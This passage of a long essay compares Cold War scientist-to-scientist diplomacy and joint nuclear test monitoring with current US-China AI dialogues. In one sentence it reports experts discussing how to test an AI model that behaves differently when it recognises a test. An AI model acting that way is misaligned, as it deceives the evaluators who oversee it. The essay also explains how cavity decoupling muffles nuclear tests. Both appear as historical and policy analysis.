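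A second task force dealt with regional conflicts. Primakov led the Soviet members and Harold Saunders led the Americans. Saunders was a former assistant secretary of state who had helped negotiate the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel, so he knew what kinds of ideas a government could use. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* (1992), he described years of discussion of Afghanistan, the Middle East, southern Africa and Central America. He said he could not claim that the group had generated any particular idea that led to a solution, but he thought it had deepened each side's understanding of how the other saw these conflicts. Organisers seldom make such an admission about their own projects, which makes his account more believable than most.

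The clearest result came after the Cold War, from work that had little to do with the superpowers. In 1993 members of the regional task force brought together people from the warring factions in Tajikistan. The group issued its first joint memorandum in March 1994, official peace negotiations began in April, and the factions signed a settlement in 1997. The dialogue was not solely responsible, because the United Nations, Russia and Iran were all pushing for talks. But its members belonged to the factions that had to make peace, and they could reach the people in charge much more easily than the American and Soviet participants could.

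### Velikhov and Gorbachev

Evgeny Velikhov came closer to a national leader than anyone else in the Cold War dialogues. He became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy in the late 1970s, around the time Gorbachev arrived in Moscow as the party secretary for agriculture. In December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, Velikhov travelled with him to London, where Gorbachev met Margaret Thatcher and argued against Reagan's missile shield. By then Velikhov had spent more than a year leading the committee of scientists that studied the shield and how cheaply the Soviet Union could defeat it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, he went to the site to help direct the response. That October, at Reykjavik, he joined the small team of Soviet and American advisers who negotiated through the night.

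Velikhov had access to Gorbachev because he was a senior official of the Soviet scientific establishment, and he would probably have known him even if no American physicist had ever visited Moscow. His meetings with Americans mattered because of this access. An idea from Frank von Hippel or his colleagues could pass through Velikhov to Gorbachev with almost no one else in between. The plan to put American seismometers near the Soviet test site took this route.

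His influence on the largest decisions is harder to separate from other people's. In February 1987 he helped to organise an international forum in Moscow at which Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just freed from internal exile, argued that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's shield. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped this condition for intermediate-range missiles, which cleared the way for the treaty of 1987. The timing is consistent with the scientists having persuaded him, but he had plenty of other reasons to drop the condition. The Reykjavik summit had already failed over it, and Alexander Yakovlev, a party official close to Gorbachev, recommended the same step in a memorandum that month. The scientists could assure Gorbachev that he risked little, because the shield was unlikely to work.

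### Why access was worth more in Moscow

American scientists usually found it easier to enter their government. They served on advisory committees, testified to Congress and wrote for newspapers, and some, like Wiesner, took jobs in the White House. But an administration could shut them out. The Johnson administration avoided Pugwash, although Kennedy had brought in people who had attended it. Johnson's officials did brief Doty's study group before it left for Moscow in December 1967, so they seem to have objected more to Pugwash itself than to contact with Soviet scientists. Edward Teller, who favoured missile defence, made better use of access to Reagan than any other physicist.

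Even with the president's support, a proposal could still need approval from Congress. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban, and Cousins spent the summer of 1963 helping to run a public campaign for it. It took Kosygin only an afternoon to endorse the trade proposals discussed in Kyiv. Nixon signed a trade agreement in 1972, but Congress attached Jackson's condition on emigration, and the Soviet government rejected the agreement on those terms in January 1975. President Carter signed a second treaty on long-range missiles in 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its vote, which it never held.

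This difference is central to Evangelista's explanation in *Unarmed Forces*. Outsiders had very few ways to influence Soviet policy, but once an idea reached the top, the leaders could adopt it quickly and silence its opponents. The American system gave outsiders more access, but also had many places where a decision could be blocked. He adds that Gorbachev's reforms weakened the scientists' advantage, because generals and weapons designers could also lobby for what they wanted as the system opened up. A few well-placed Soviet scientists were therefore worth more to a dialogue than a larger number of eminent Americans, but only while the Soviet system remained closed and its leader was willing to listen. A less sympathetic leader could have ended their influence just as quickly.

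China today looks more like the closed version of this system. No Chinese participant in the talks with Americans is publicly known to advise Xi Jinping as Velikhov advised Gorbachev. The Politburo has invited AI scientists to lecture on the technology, including Gao Wen of Peking University in 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025, but these lectures are formal occasions.

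### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The AI dialogue that has tried hardest to get ideas to national leaders began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center's founding head, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. The dialogue resembles the later Dartmouth task forces more than Pugwash, because the participants are mainly former officials and specialists in security policy. Two of the Americans, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, worked in the Obama White House. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They kept meeting through the pandemic and a change of American president.

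They discuss AI in weapons and other national security systems. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they worked on the first six terms of a glossary, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared how agencies of each government already defined the terms, rather than trying to write shared definitions. Definitions can differ so much that two governments could each promise to renounce autonomous weapons and mean quite different machines. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government limited the category it wanted to ban to lethal weapons that, among other things, no human can switch off.

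The teams also reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings published this understanding in the spring of 2024, shortly before the first official AI talks. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the statement, but the American half has a simpler explanation. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human involved in every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Washington did not need a think tank to suggest the idea or to carry it to Beijing. This does not explain why China agreed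 that November after holding back earlier. Chinese participants in the dialogue may have assured their government that the sentence was harmless, or that the Americans meant it, which is the kind of help an unofficial dialogue can give. But no official from either country has publicly said that this happened, and no published document traces the wording from one meeting to the other.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation recorded after seven years of meetings, neither Hass nor Edelman, both participants, takes credit for the Lima statement. Edelman says that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than an official one, and that it lets governments explore ideas with "total deniability". Deniability makes the meetings useful to officials, but it also gives an official who borrows an idea little reason to say so. The proof of influence that a donor might want will therefore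 often be hard to find.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. His ban on AI nuclear launches built on the Lima statement, so he was developing an idea that came from the leaders. He also asked for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government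 publicly endorsed the proposals.

### The official talks, 2024–2026

The first official talks went badly. Biden and Xi endorsed an AI dialogue in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with poorly matched delegations. Hass calls the attempt "shambolic" and says the two sides had different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. They did not meet again while Biden was president, so the dialogue produced one session in more than a year. The change of administration then left the subject without official talks for another twenty months. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round.

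The new talks took place on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's offices in Manhattan, where US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. American officials proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that they kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

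On 24 September, Trump did not sound ready to agree to anything. In a statement quoted in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. In the talks that followed, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. By 26 September, the governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next session was set for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American statement used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one used "AI". The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

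Jiang proposed a hotline about two weeks before the channel came, but work on the channel had probably already begun, because governments rarely design a proposal and clear it with each other that quickly. Jiang also wanted a line between the armed forces, while the Treasury negotiated something broader. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make rivals less opaque to each other. The steps restrain neither country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

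Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at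 Third Summit* (2026). For now, the evidence for an agreement on military decisions is one cabinet secretary's description of it. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What a Treasury lead means for scientists

The trade channel involves senior officials in both governments. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, much closer to Xi than the diplomats who went to Geneva. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks the "green light from the top in China" matters even if the talks cover very little at first. Once Xi has approved a subject, Chinese officials and experts can discuss it with less fear of getting ahead of their leaders.

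But it is probably a harder channel for scientists to enter. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants have spent seven years among people who work on security. This made sense in Beijing, where the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. Washington has no equivalent and divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. With the Treasury in charge, the people closest to the talks are trade negotiators, bankers and company executives. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the summits in both Beijing and Washington. This has a Cold War precedent in Kyiv, where Kosygin sent for a banker.

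The Treasury does have a reason to call on scientists. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trade officials cannot do this by themselves. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event as Chan, said the exchanges could cover topics such as how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Scientists who have already discussed such problems could supply the substance of an official session. But they would then depend on the state of the trade talks, and a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could lead officials to cancel a meeting about model testing.

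### Whether anyone would answer

Even a channel with the leaders' approval may fail when someone needs it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, Chinese officials did not take their American counterparts' calls on the existing military crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes this to the Chinese system, in which junior officers cannot speak for the government and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Jiang's hotline is for cases in which one country's defensive AI reacts to an intrusion, the other country's AI treats the reaction as an attack, and people have minutes to find out what happened. Leaving decisions to the leader alone helped the scientists Gorbachev listened to, but in an emergency it could mean that an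 American official's call goes unanswered.

One remedy is to make the messages routine. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications in fixed formats around the clock, so that staff can send one without waiting for a political decision about what to say. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in copying them but points out that the centres pass on what governments know about their own missiles and tests, whereas private companies hold most of the information about frontier models. Some of the AI hacking incidents of 2026 came to light only when the companies reported them. An American official could therefore reply promptly to Beijing without knowing what an American company's model had done.

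## Joint measurement of nuclear tests and warheads

A government that does not trust its rival's reports may still accept a measurement, especially if its own scientists helped to make it. American and Soviet scientists tried this with nuclear explosions from 1958, and with a radar and a live warhead in the 1980s. They usually got the physics right, but how much that mattered depended on whether the governments' dispute was actually about facts.

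### The Geneva experts

In July 1958, four Western and four Eastern countries sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. Unlike Pugwash, this Conference of Experts was an official meeting, and it reached agreement in seven weeks. The experts designed a network of 160 to 170 land-based listening posts and about ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, or about a third of the Hiroshima bomb). Between 20 and 100 tremors a year would still look suspicious, and inspectors might have to visit those sites.

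The experts had data from only one American underground test. The United States carried out more that October, and the signals were weaker than expected. In January 1959, American officials told the Soviets that the network would perform worse than the experts had promised. Soviet negotiators regarded the science as settled and suspected a pretext.

Recording a tremor is easier than telling whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes the ground away in some directions and pulls it back in others. When the tremor is weak, background noise may hide that first movement. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) lists other clues: the depth of the source, the mixture of frequencies,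 and the strength of the waves that pass through the Earth compared with those that run along its surface. Explosions are short and sharp, so they produce weak surface waves for their size and plenty of high frequencies. On 14 September 1979 a Norwegian array recorded a distant earthquake at low frequencies and a half-kiloton Soviet test at higher ones.

### Muffling a test

In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues worked out how a country might hide an underground nuclear test in violation of a ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and presses on them too gently to break them. The walls spring back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling. American opponents of a test ban argued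 that it could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, a figure that von Hippel and colleagues call exaggerated.

To see what such a factor means, one needs the relation between an explosion's seismic magnitude and its yield, the energy it releases:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and seismologists find *a* and *b* from tests of known size. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) add a correction for the rock under each test site and note that the American government kept its constants secret. In 1992, Frode Ringdal and colleagues published values of about 4.45 for *a* and 0.75 for *b* at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. A one-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Magnitude is a logarithm of the size of the waves, so if the waves are 300 times weaker,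 the magnitude falls by log 300, or about 2.5, to roughly 2.0.

Amramina and Pilipenko think a good monitoring system should identify events from about magnitude 2.5 upward, so it would miss this one-kiloton test. But cavities muffle explosions less well than the theory suggested. In 1966 American scientists exploded a small device in a salt cavity in Mississippi. They expected the signal to be reduced about 200 times, but measured a reduction of about 60 times, and less at high frequencies. A Soviet test of about eight kilotons in 1976, in a cavity rather small for the charge, reduced the signal only about 30 times. With a factor of 60, the magnitude of the one-kiloton test falls by 1.8 units to about 2.7, and the network would detect it. The largest test that a cheat could keep below magnitude 2.5 falls from about five kilotons to about 0.6. These figures are rough, because they apply the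 equation to explosions smaller than those used to derive it.

### Sealed boxes and the number of inspections

At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", inside the country being monitored. Foreign experts would visit to collect the records and check the seals, so none of them would have to live there. Three months later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three such stations on Soviet soil, and few Pugwash ideas reached a leader's letter so quickly. But the stations could only reduce the number of unexplained tremors, and the Americans still wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some of them.

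Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept three, as Cousins heard in Moscow. The Americans had earlier asked for 20, but lowered their demand partly because better research showed fewer Soviet earthquakes of the relevant size. Suppose that there are 70 unexplained tremors in a year, and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, seven visits give them a 10% chance of visiting the test site, and three visits give them about 4%. If better seismographs left only 20 tremors unexplained, three visits would give them a 15% chance. Better instruments could therefore have helped more than four extra inspections. Neither government bargained this way. Khrushchev feared spies, Kennedy had to satisfy the Senate, and the partial ban of 1963 left the dispute unsettled.

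### False charges of cheating

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1976 both countries said they were observing the limit, although the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismic stations anywhere in the world could detect an explosion that large, so the argument was now about its exact size.

The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the cooler rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets them through. A Soviet test therefore produced stronger signals at distant stations than an American test of the same size. American scientists had seen such a difference between sites in 1965, when a formula based on Nevada tests put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the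 data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. Van der Vink and Paine trace American officials' repeated accusations of "likely" Soviet violations between 1981 and 1990 to this choice.

The same officials misdescribed the uncertainty in yield estimates. Seismologists said their estimates were good to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might well have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and a Soviet planner faced an equal chance that it would be measured at more than 600. Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K*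 raised to the power 1/√*Z*, so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

Paine was not neutral. As a congressional aide he had worked on legislation to limit testing, and he later joined the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group that paid for the joint seismic project. But in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the charges.

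### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited Reagan to do the same, but Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. Several people then thought of putting independent seismometers near the test sites. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov, who could take ideas straight to Gorbachev, proposed a private laboratory to detect explosions. Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, designed clusters of stations for an international group of legislators. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986. Cochran recalls in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that this attempt ended when a Soviet diplomat insisted that he add a call for Reagan to join the moratorium.

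Cochran presented his plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and on 28 May Velikhov signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind. One passage of the memoir by von Hippel and colleagues mistakenly dates the workshop to May 1985. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) confirms that it took place in 1986, and in May 1985 there was no moratorium to verify. The Soviets built the stations in Kazakhstan, and NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. Cochran remembers leaving a meeting of funders in New York with $500,000 from each of three foundations.

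Velikhov had signed before he had all the permissions he needed. The American team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment to show that outsiders could verify a test ban, but officials would not let the team continue to Kazakhstan. Velikhov and Cochran then signed a note stating that the research did not depend on recording nuclear tests. Hoffman (2010), drawing on Soviet documents in *The Glasnost tours*, adds that the Soviet military insisted on switching the monitors off if testing resumed. The scientists agreed not to record tests and set up the first station on 9 July.

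The stations were 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. In 1987 the team lowered better seismometers into boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to learn how well the rock carried seismic waves. During one trial the recorder began to move two minutes before the scheduled explosion, and several people thought the charge had gone off early. A seismologist from San Diego recognised the signal as a distant earthquake, and the explosion followed on schedule.

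The Reagan administration was slower to admit the Soviet seismologists. In 1986 it kept them out of Nevada, so they had to choose their station sites without visiting them. The stations opened in 1988. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations at such distances could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons and locate them to within three to five kilometres. Waves from Semipalatinsk arrived more than twice as strong as waves from an equal explosion in Nevada. After correcting for this difference, both teams concluded that no Soviet test at Semipalatinsk had broken the 150-kiloton limit.

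The seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that they had only refined what specialists already knew. Pilipenko works at the institute that supplied the Soviet team. The project mattered because politicians and journalists could watch it. It also had an advantage that methods for verifying AI agreements may lack, because an explosion's signal travels through the ground well beyond a secret site.

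### The effect in Congress

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station began work, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credited the vote to the project, which it thought had persuaded moderates such as Les Aspin that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. That is plausible, though NRDC was promoting its own work, and Gorbachev's moratorium and the Chernobyl accident had also strengthened the case for a pause. The House dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October, and in return the administration agreed to send two unratified testing treaties to the Senate. Gorbachev's moratorium ended with a Soviet test in February 1987.

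The administration now promoted its own method of measuring yield, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. But technicians must know in advance where and when the bomb will explode, so the method cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had handled nuclear policy at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a test ban saw this limitation as a virtue, because discussing CORRTEX used up time. *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* (Hackett 1987) contains an earlier discussion among Gaffney and other officials of their real objection to a ban.

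In August 1988 the two governments tried CORRTEX on an American explosion in Nevada. It gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The CORRTEX result was within the method's stated error, but it hardly supported the claim that seismology was too inaccurate to use. In 1990 the governments agreed on verification rules that allowed both on-site measurement and seismic stations in the country conducting the test.

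Congress stopped American testing with a law that President Bush signed in October 1992. The law imposed a nine-month pause, allowed no more than 15 tests after that until the end of 1996, and then banned testing unless another country tested. The Soviet Union had already dissolved. Its last test was in 1990, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan, which grew after two tests leaked radioactive gas in 1989, had helped close the Semipalatinsk test site. Russia and France had also suspended testing. These events explain the timing much better than the seismologists' work, which had removed one argument against a ban. In 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It has not come into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

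### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The seismic project gave Velikhov a way to bring Americans to other secret places. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, but the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Reagan administration called it a violation and said it was designed to direct interceptors in battle. Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space, and Velikhov repeated this story in War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov* (1986). In September 1987 he brought three congressmen, their aides, Cochran and Archambeau to see the radar.

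The visitors spent four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs. They found that the walls could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and the spacing of the receivers showed that the radar's wavelength was too long to direct interceptors. Both findings were evidence against the Pentagon's account. But the delegation went further and announced that the radar did not yet violate the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

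The administration was right on that point. Katayev (1986), a member of the Central Committee's staff, had admitted in a private note nine months earlier that the radar broke the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation publicly in 1989, and the government began to tear the radar down. The CIA had privately concluded in June 1986 that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviets had chosen the site partly to save money. The visitors made the radar's real purpose harder to deny, but they missed a violation that anyone could have found with a map and the text of the treaty. Von Hippel and his co-authors do not mention this mistake in their account of the visit.

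A State Department spokesman suggested at the time that the tour might be a propaganda ploy, though he also welcomed it as a small step towards openness. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* pointed out that the tour suited Soviet hopes of using the ABM Treaty to slow American missile defence. These critics were right about the motive. When the Soviet leadership approved the seismic project in the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), it also told its propaganda department to arrange a newspaper interview and a television report.

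Soviet officials did not always want visitors, even when the publicity was useful. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed in *Reference note* to show Americans a laser at Sary Shagan that the Pentagon described as a weapon. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that the visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Velikhov finally took a group there in July 1989, von Hippel found lasers no more powerful than those Western factories could buy.

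The Soviet hosts chose what to show and when, which is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a four-hour tour. They had much less control over the seismic results, because the Americans brought their own instruments and recorded for years, and nobody could alter how the rock carried the waves. But neither the tours nor the seismometers could reveal what the Soviet Union was hiding elsewhere, including its biological weapons programme.

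### A warhead on the Black Sea

In the late 1980s Soviet negotiators wanted to limit American nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Americans replied that nobody could tell these missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. The US Navy also refused to reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons, because many foreign ports might turn those ships away. Soviet scientists disagreed about how well instruments could detect warheads, and one institute director claimed that he could detect one from kilometres away. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) explains that a joint American and Soviet group calculated a range of only tens of metres for an unshielded warhead.

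Velikhov and Cochran arranged to test this on a real warhead. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, they boarded the cruiser *Slava*, which carried a single nuclear cruise missile for the occasion. Gorbachev had overruled the strong objections of Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory. The Soviets had rehearsed the visit for weeks. A KGB officer watched the Americans to limit them to ten minutes of measurement, but Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, admits that they stretched this to about 24 by including setup and calibration time. Their detector, about 70 centimetres from the warhead, picked up gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

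In the most useful of the seven experiments, Soviet helicopters flew past the missile with counters for neutrons, which plutonium emits as some of its atoms split. At about 30 metres, the counters registered nearly seven neutrons a second above the background, well over the detection threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres, they registered 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7, according to Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*. The 70-metre range that participants usually give was therefore close to the limit on that day, although the designers thought the system could reach 100 to 150 metres. The Soviet Navy had already used the system secretly to look for warheads on American ships.

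The experiment settled the argument about range, and two of the other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead. The experiment did not show that anyone could verify a ban. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) acknowledge in *The Black Sea Experiment* that detection was easy because the missile sat above deck in an unshielded launcher. A navy that wanted to cheat could shield its warheads or store them near a reactor.

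Khariton's worry also had some basis. The American team concluded that brief measurements would not reveal sensitive design details, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory compared the warhead's gamma rays with those expected from American designs. Cochran heard that they had worked out the general type of warhead, but he thought this disclosure was harmless.

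Cochran told General Colin Powell, the senior American military officer, that the Soviets might take their short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships if the Americans did the same. Powell wrote back in December 1989 that the idea did not fit the way the navy operated, that putting the weapons back in a crisis could alarm an opponent, and that no effective means of verification existed. In September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would remove them, and Gorbachev followed within days. The political situation had by then changed far more than the verification technology, and the two countries removed the weapons without a treaty or any joint verification.

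### Taking warheads apart

The group that had calculated the detection ranges also studied how to verify the destruction of warheads. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the missiles but not their warheads. A Reagan administration official explained that verifying the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive. Von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev led the study from 1987. In a 1990 book, they and their colleagues proposed ways to confirm that a warhead had entered a dismantling plant and that its nuclear material had come out, without revealing its design to inspectors.

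Congress asked the Department of Energy for its own study. The department questioned how useful the method would be when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had, though it did not dispute the method itself. The objection was fair because a country could destroy 1,000 warheads in front of inspectors and keep others the inspectors didn't know about. Steve Fetter, an American physicist in the group, offered a partial answer. Neutrons in a plutonium-producing reactor slowly change traces of other elements in its graphite, so a sample can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime. A US government laboratory confirmed that the technique works, but no arms control agreement has used it.

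A simpler idea had a larger practical effect. At a follow-up workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff of MIT suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted and sold 500 tons, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. This government programme can be traced unusually clearly to a conversation at a scientists' meeting, and Neff's proposal offered money to a government that badly needed it.

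## Common technical ground in nuclear physics and AI

American and Soviet seismologists opened a station together in Kazakhstan six weeks after their sponsors signed an agreement, partly because they had learned the same physics. Experts from rival countries may share three kinds of knowledge: basic theory about how a technology works, measurements of what a particular weapon or AI model can do, and forecasts of what will happen if people go on building and using it. The usual objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is correct about basic theory, since physicists understood the bomb and nobody fully understands an AI model. But American and Soviet scientists talked even though they disagreed a good deal about measurement and forecasts.

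### What the physicists agreed on

Physicists published the main facts about nuclear fission in 1939, before wartime secrecy set in. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official history outlining how it had built the bomb. In 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, scientists compared their measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium split when neutrons strike them. Laboratories in several countries had made these measurements separately and in secret, and the results agreed closely. Participants at the first Pugwash conference in 1957 already accepted that the bombs worked and understood why.

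The scientists could also agree on what the blast from one bomb would do to a city:

*R* = *k* × ∛*Y*

The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of damage to buildings is proportional to the cube root of its yield, with a constant that depends on the kind of damage. Physicists in Moscow and Princeton would both calculate that a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as another wrecks buildings ten times as far away.

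Weapons designers still made mistakes. They expected the Bikini test of March 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react. But they soon found the error and corrected for it in later designs.

The long dispute over seismic monitoring showed that agreeing on theory did not settle how to measure a rival's tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) opens his warnings for AI with the two governments' disagreement over a test ban in early 1963, which he reduces to a single number. That disagreement stemmed from familiar disputes about unexplained tremors and spying.

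Forecasts divided the scientists even more. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, then a Soviet weapons designer, estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. He assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. That same year, the physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter argued in a book that the danger from test fallout was negligible. To see how much Sakharov's assumption matters, suppose fallout gives each of a billion people an extra dose of one millisievert, about as much as they get from natural sources in five months. If the risk of a fatal cancer is 5% per sievert and falls in proportion to the dose, 50,000 people will die. If doses below 100 millisieverts are harmless, nobody will. Two scientists could therefore accept every measurement of the fallout and still disagree about whether it would kill 50,000 people or nobody.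 They could disagree in the same way about whether missile defences would speed up the arms race or, from 1983, about whether smoke from burning cities would cool the planet.

The Cold War talks did not depend on agreed forecasts. Doty's study group met largely to argue about them. Its members needed enough common theory to follow each other's reasoning, and some idea of what evidence should change their minds. AI researchers easily have enough common theory, but they have more trouble saying what evidence should change their minds.

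### Familiar methods, unpredictable models

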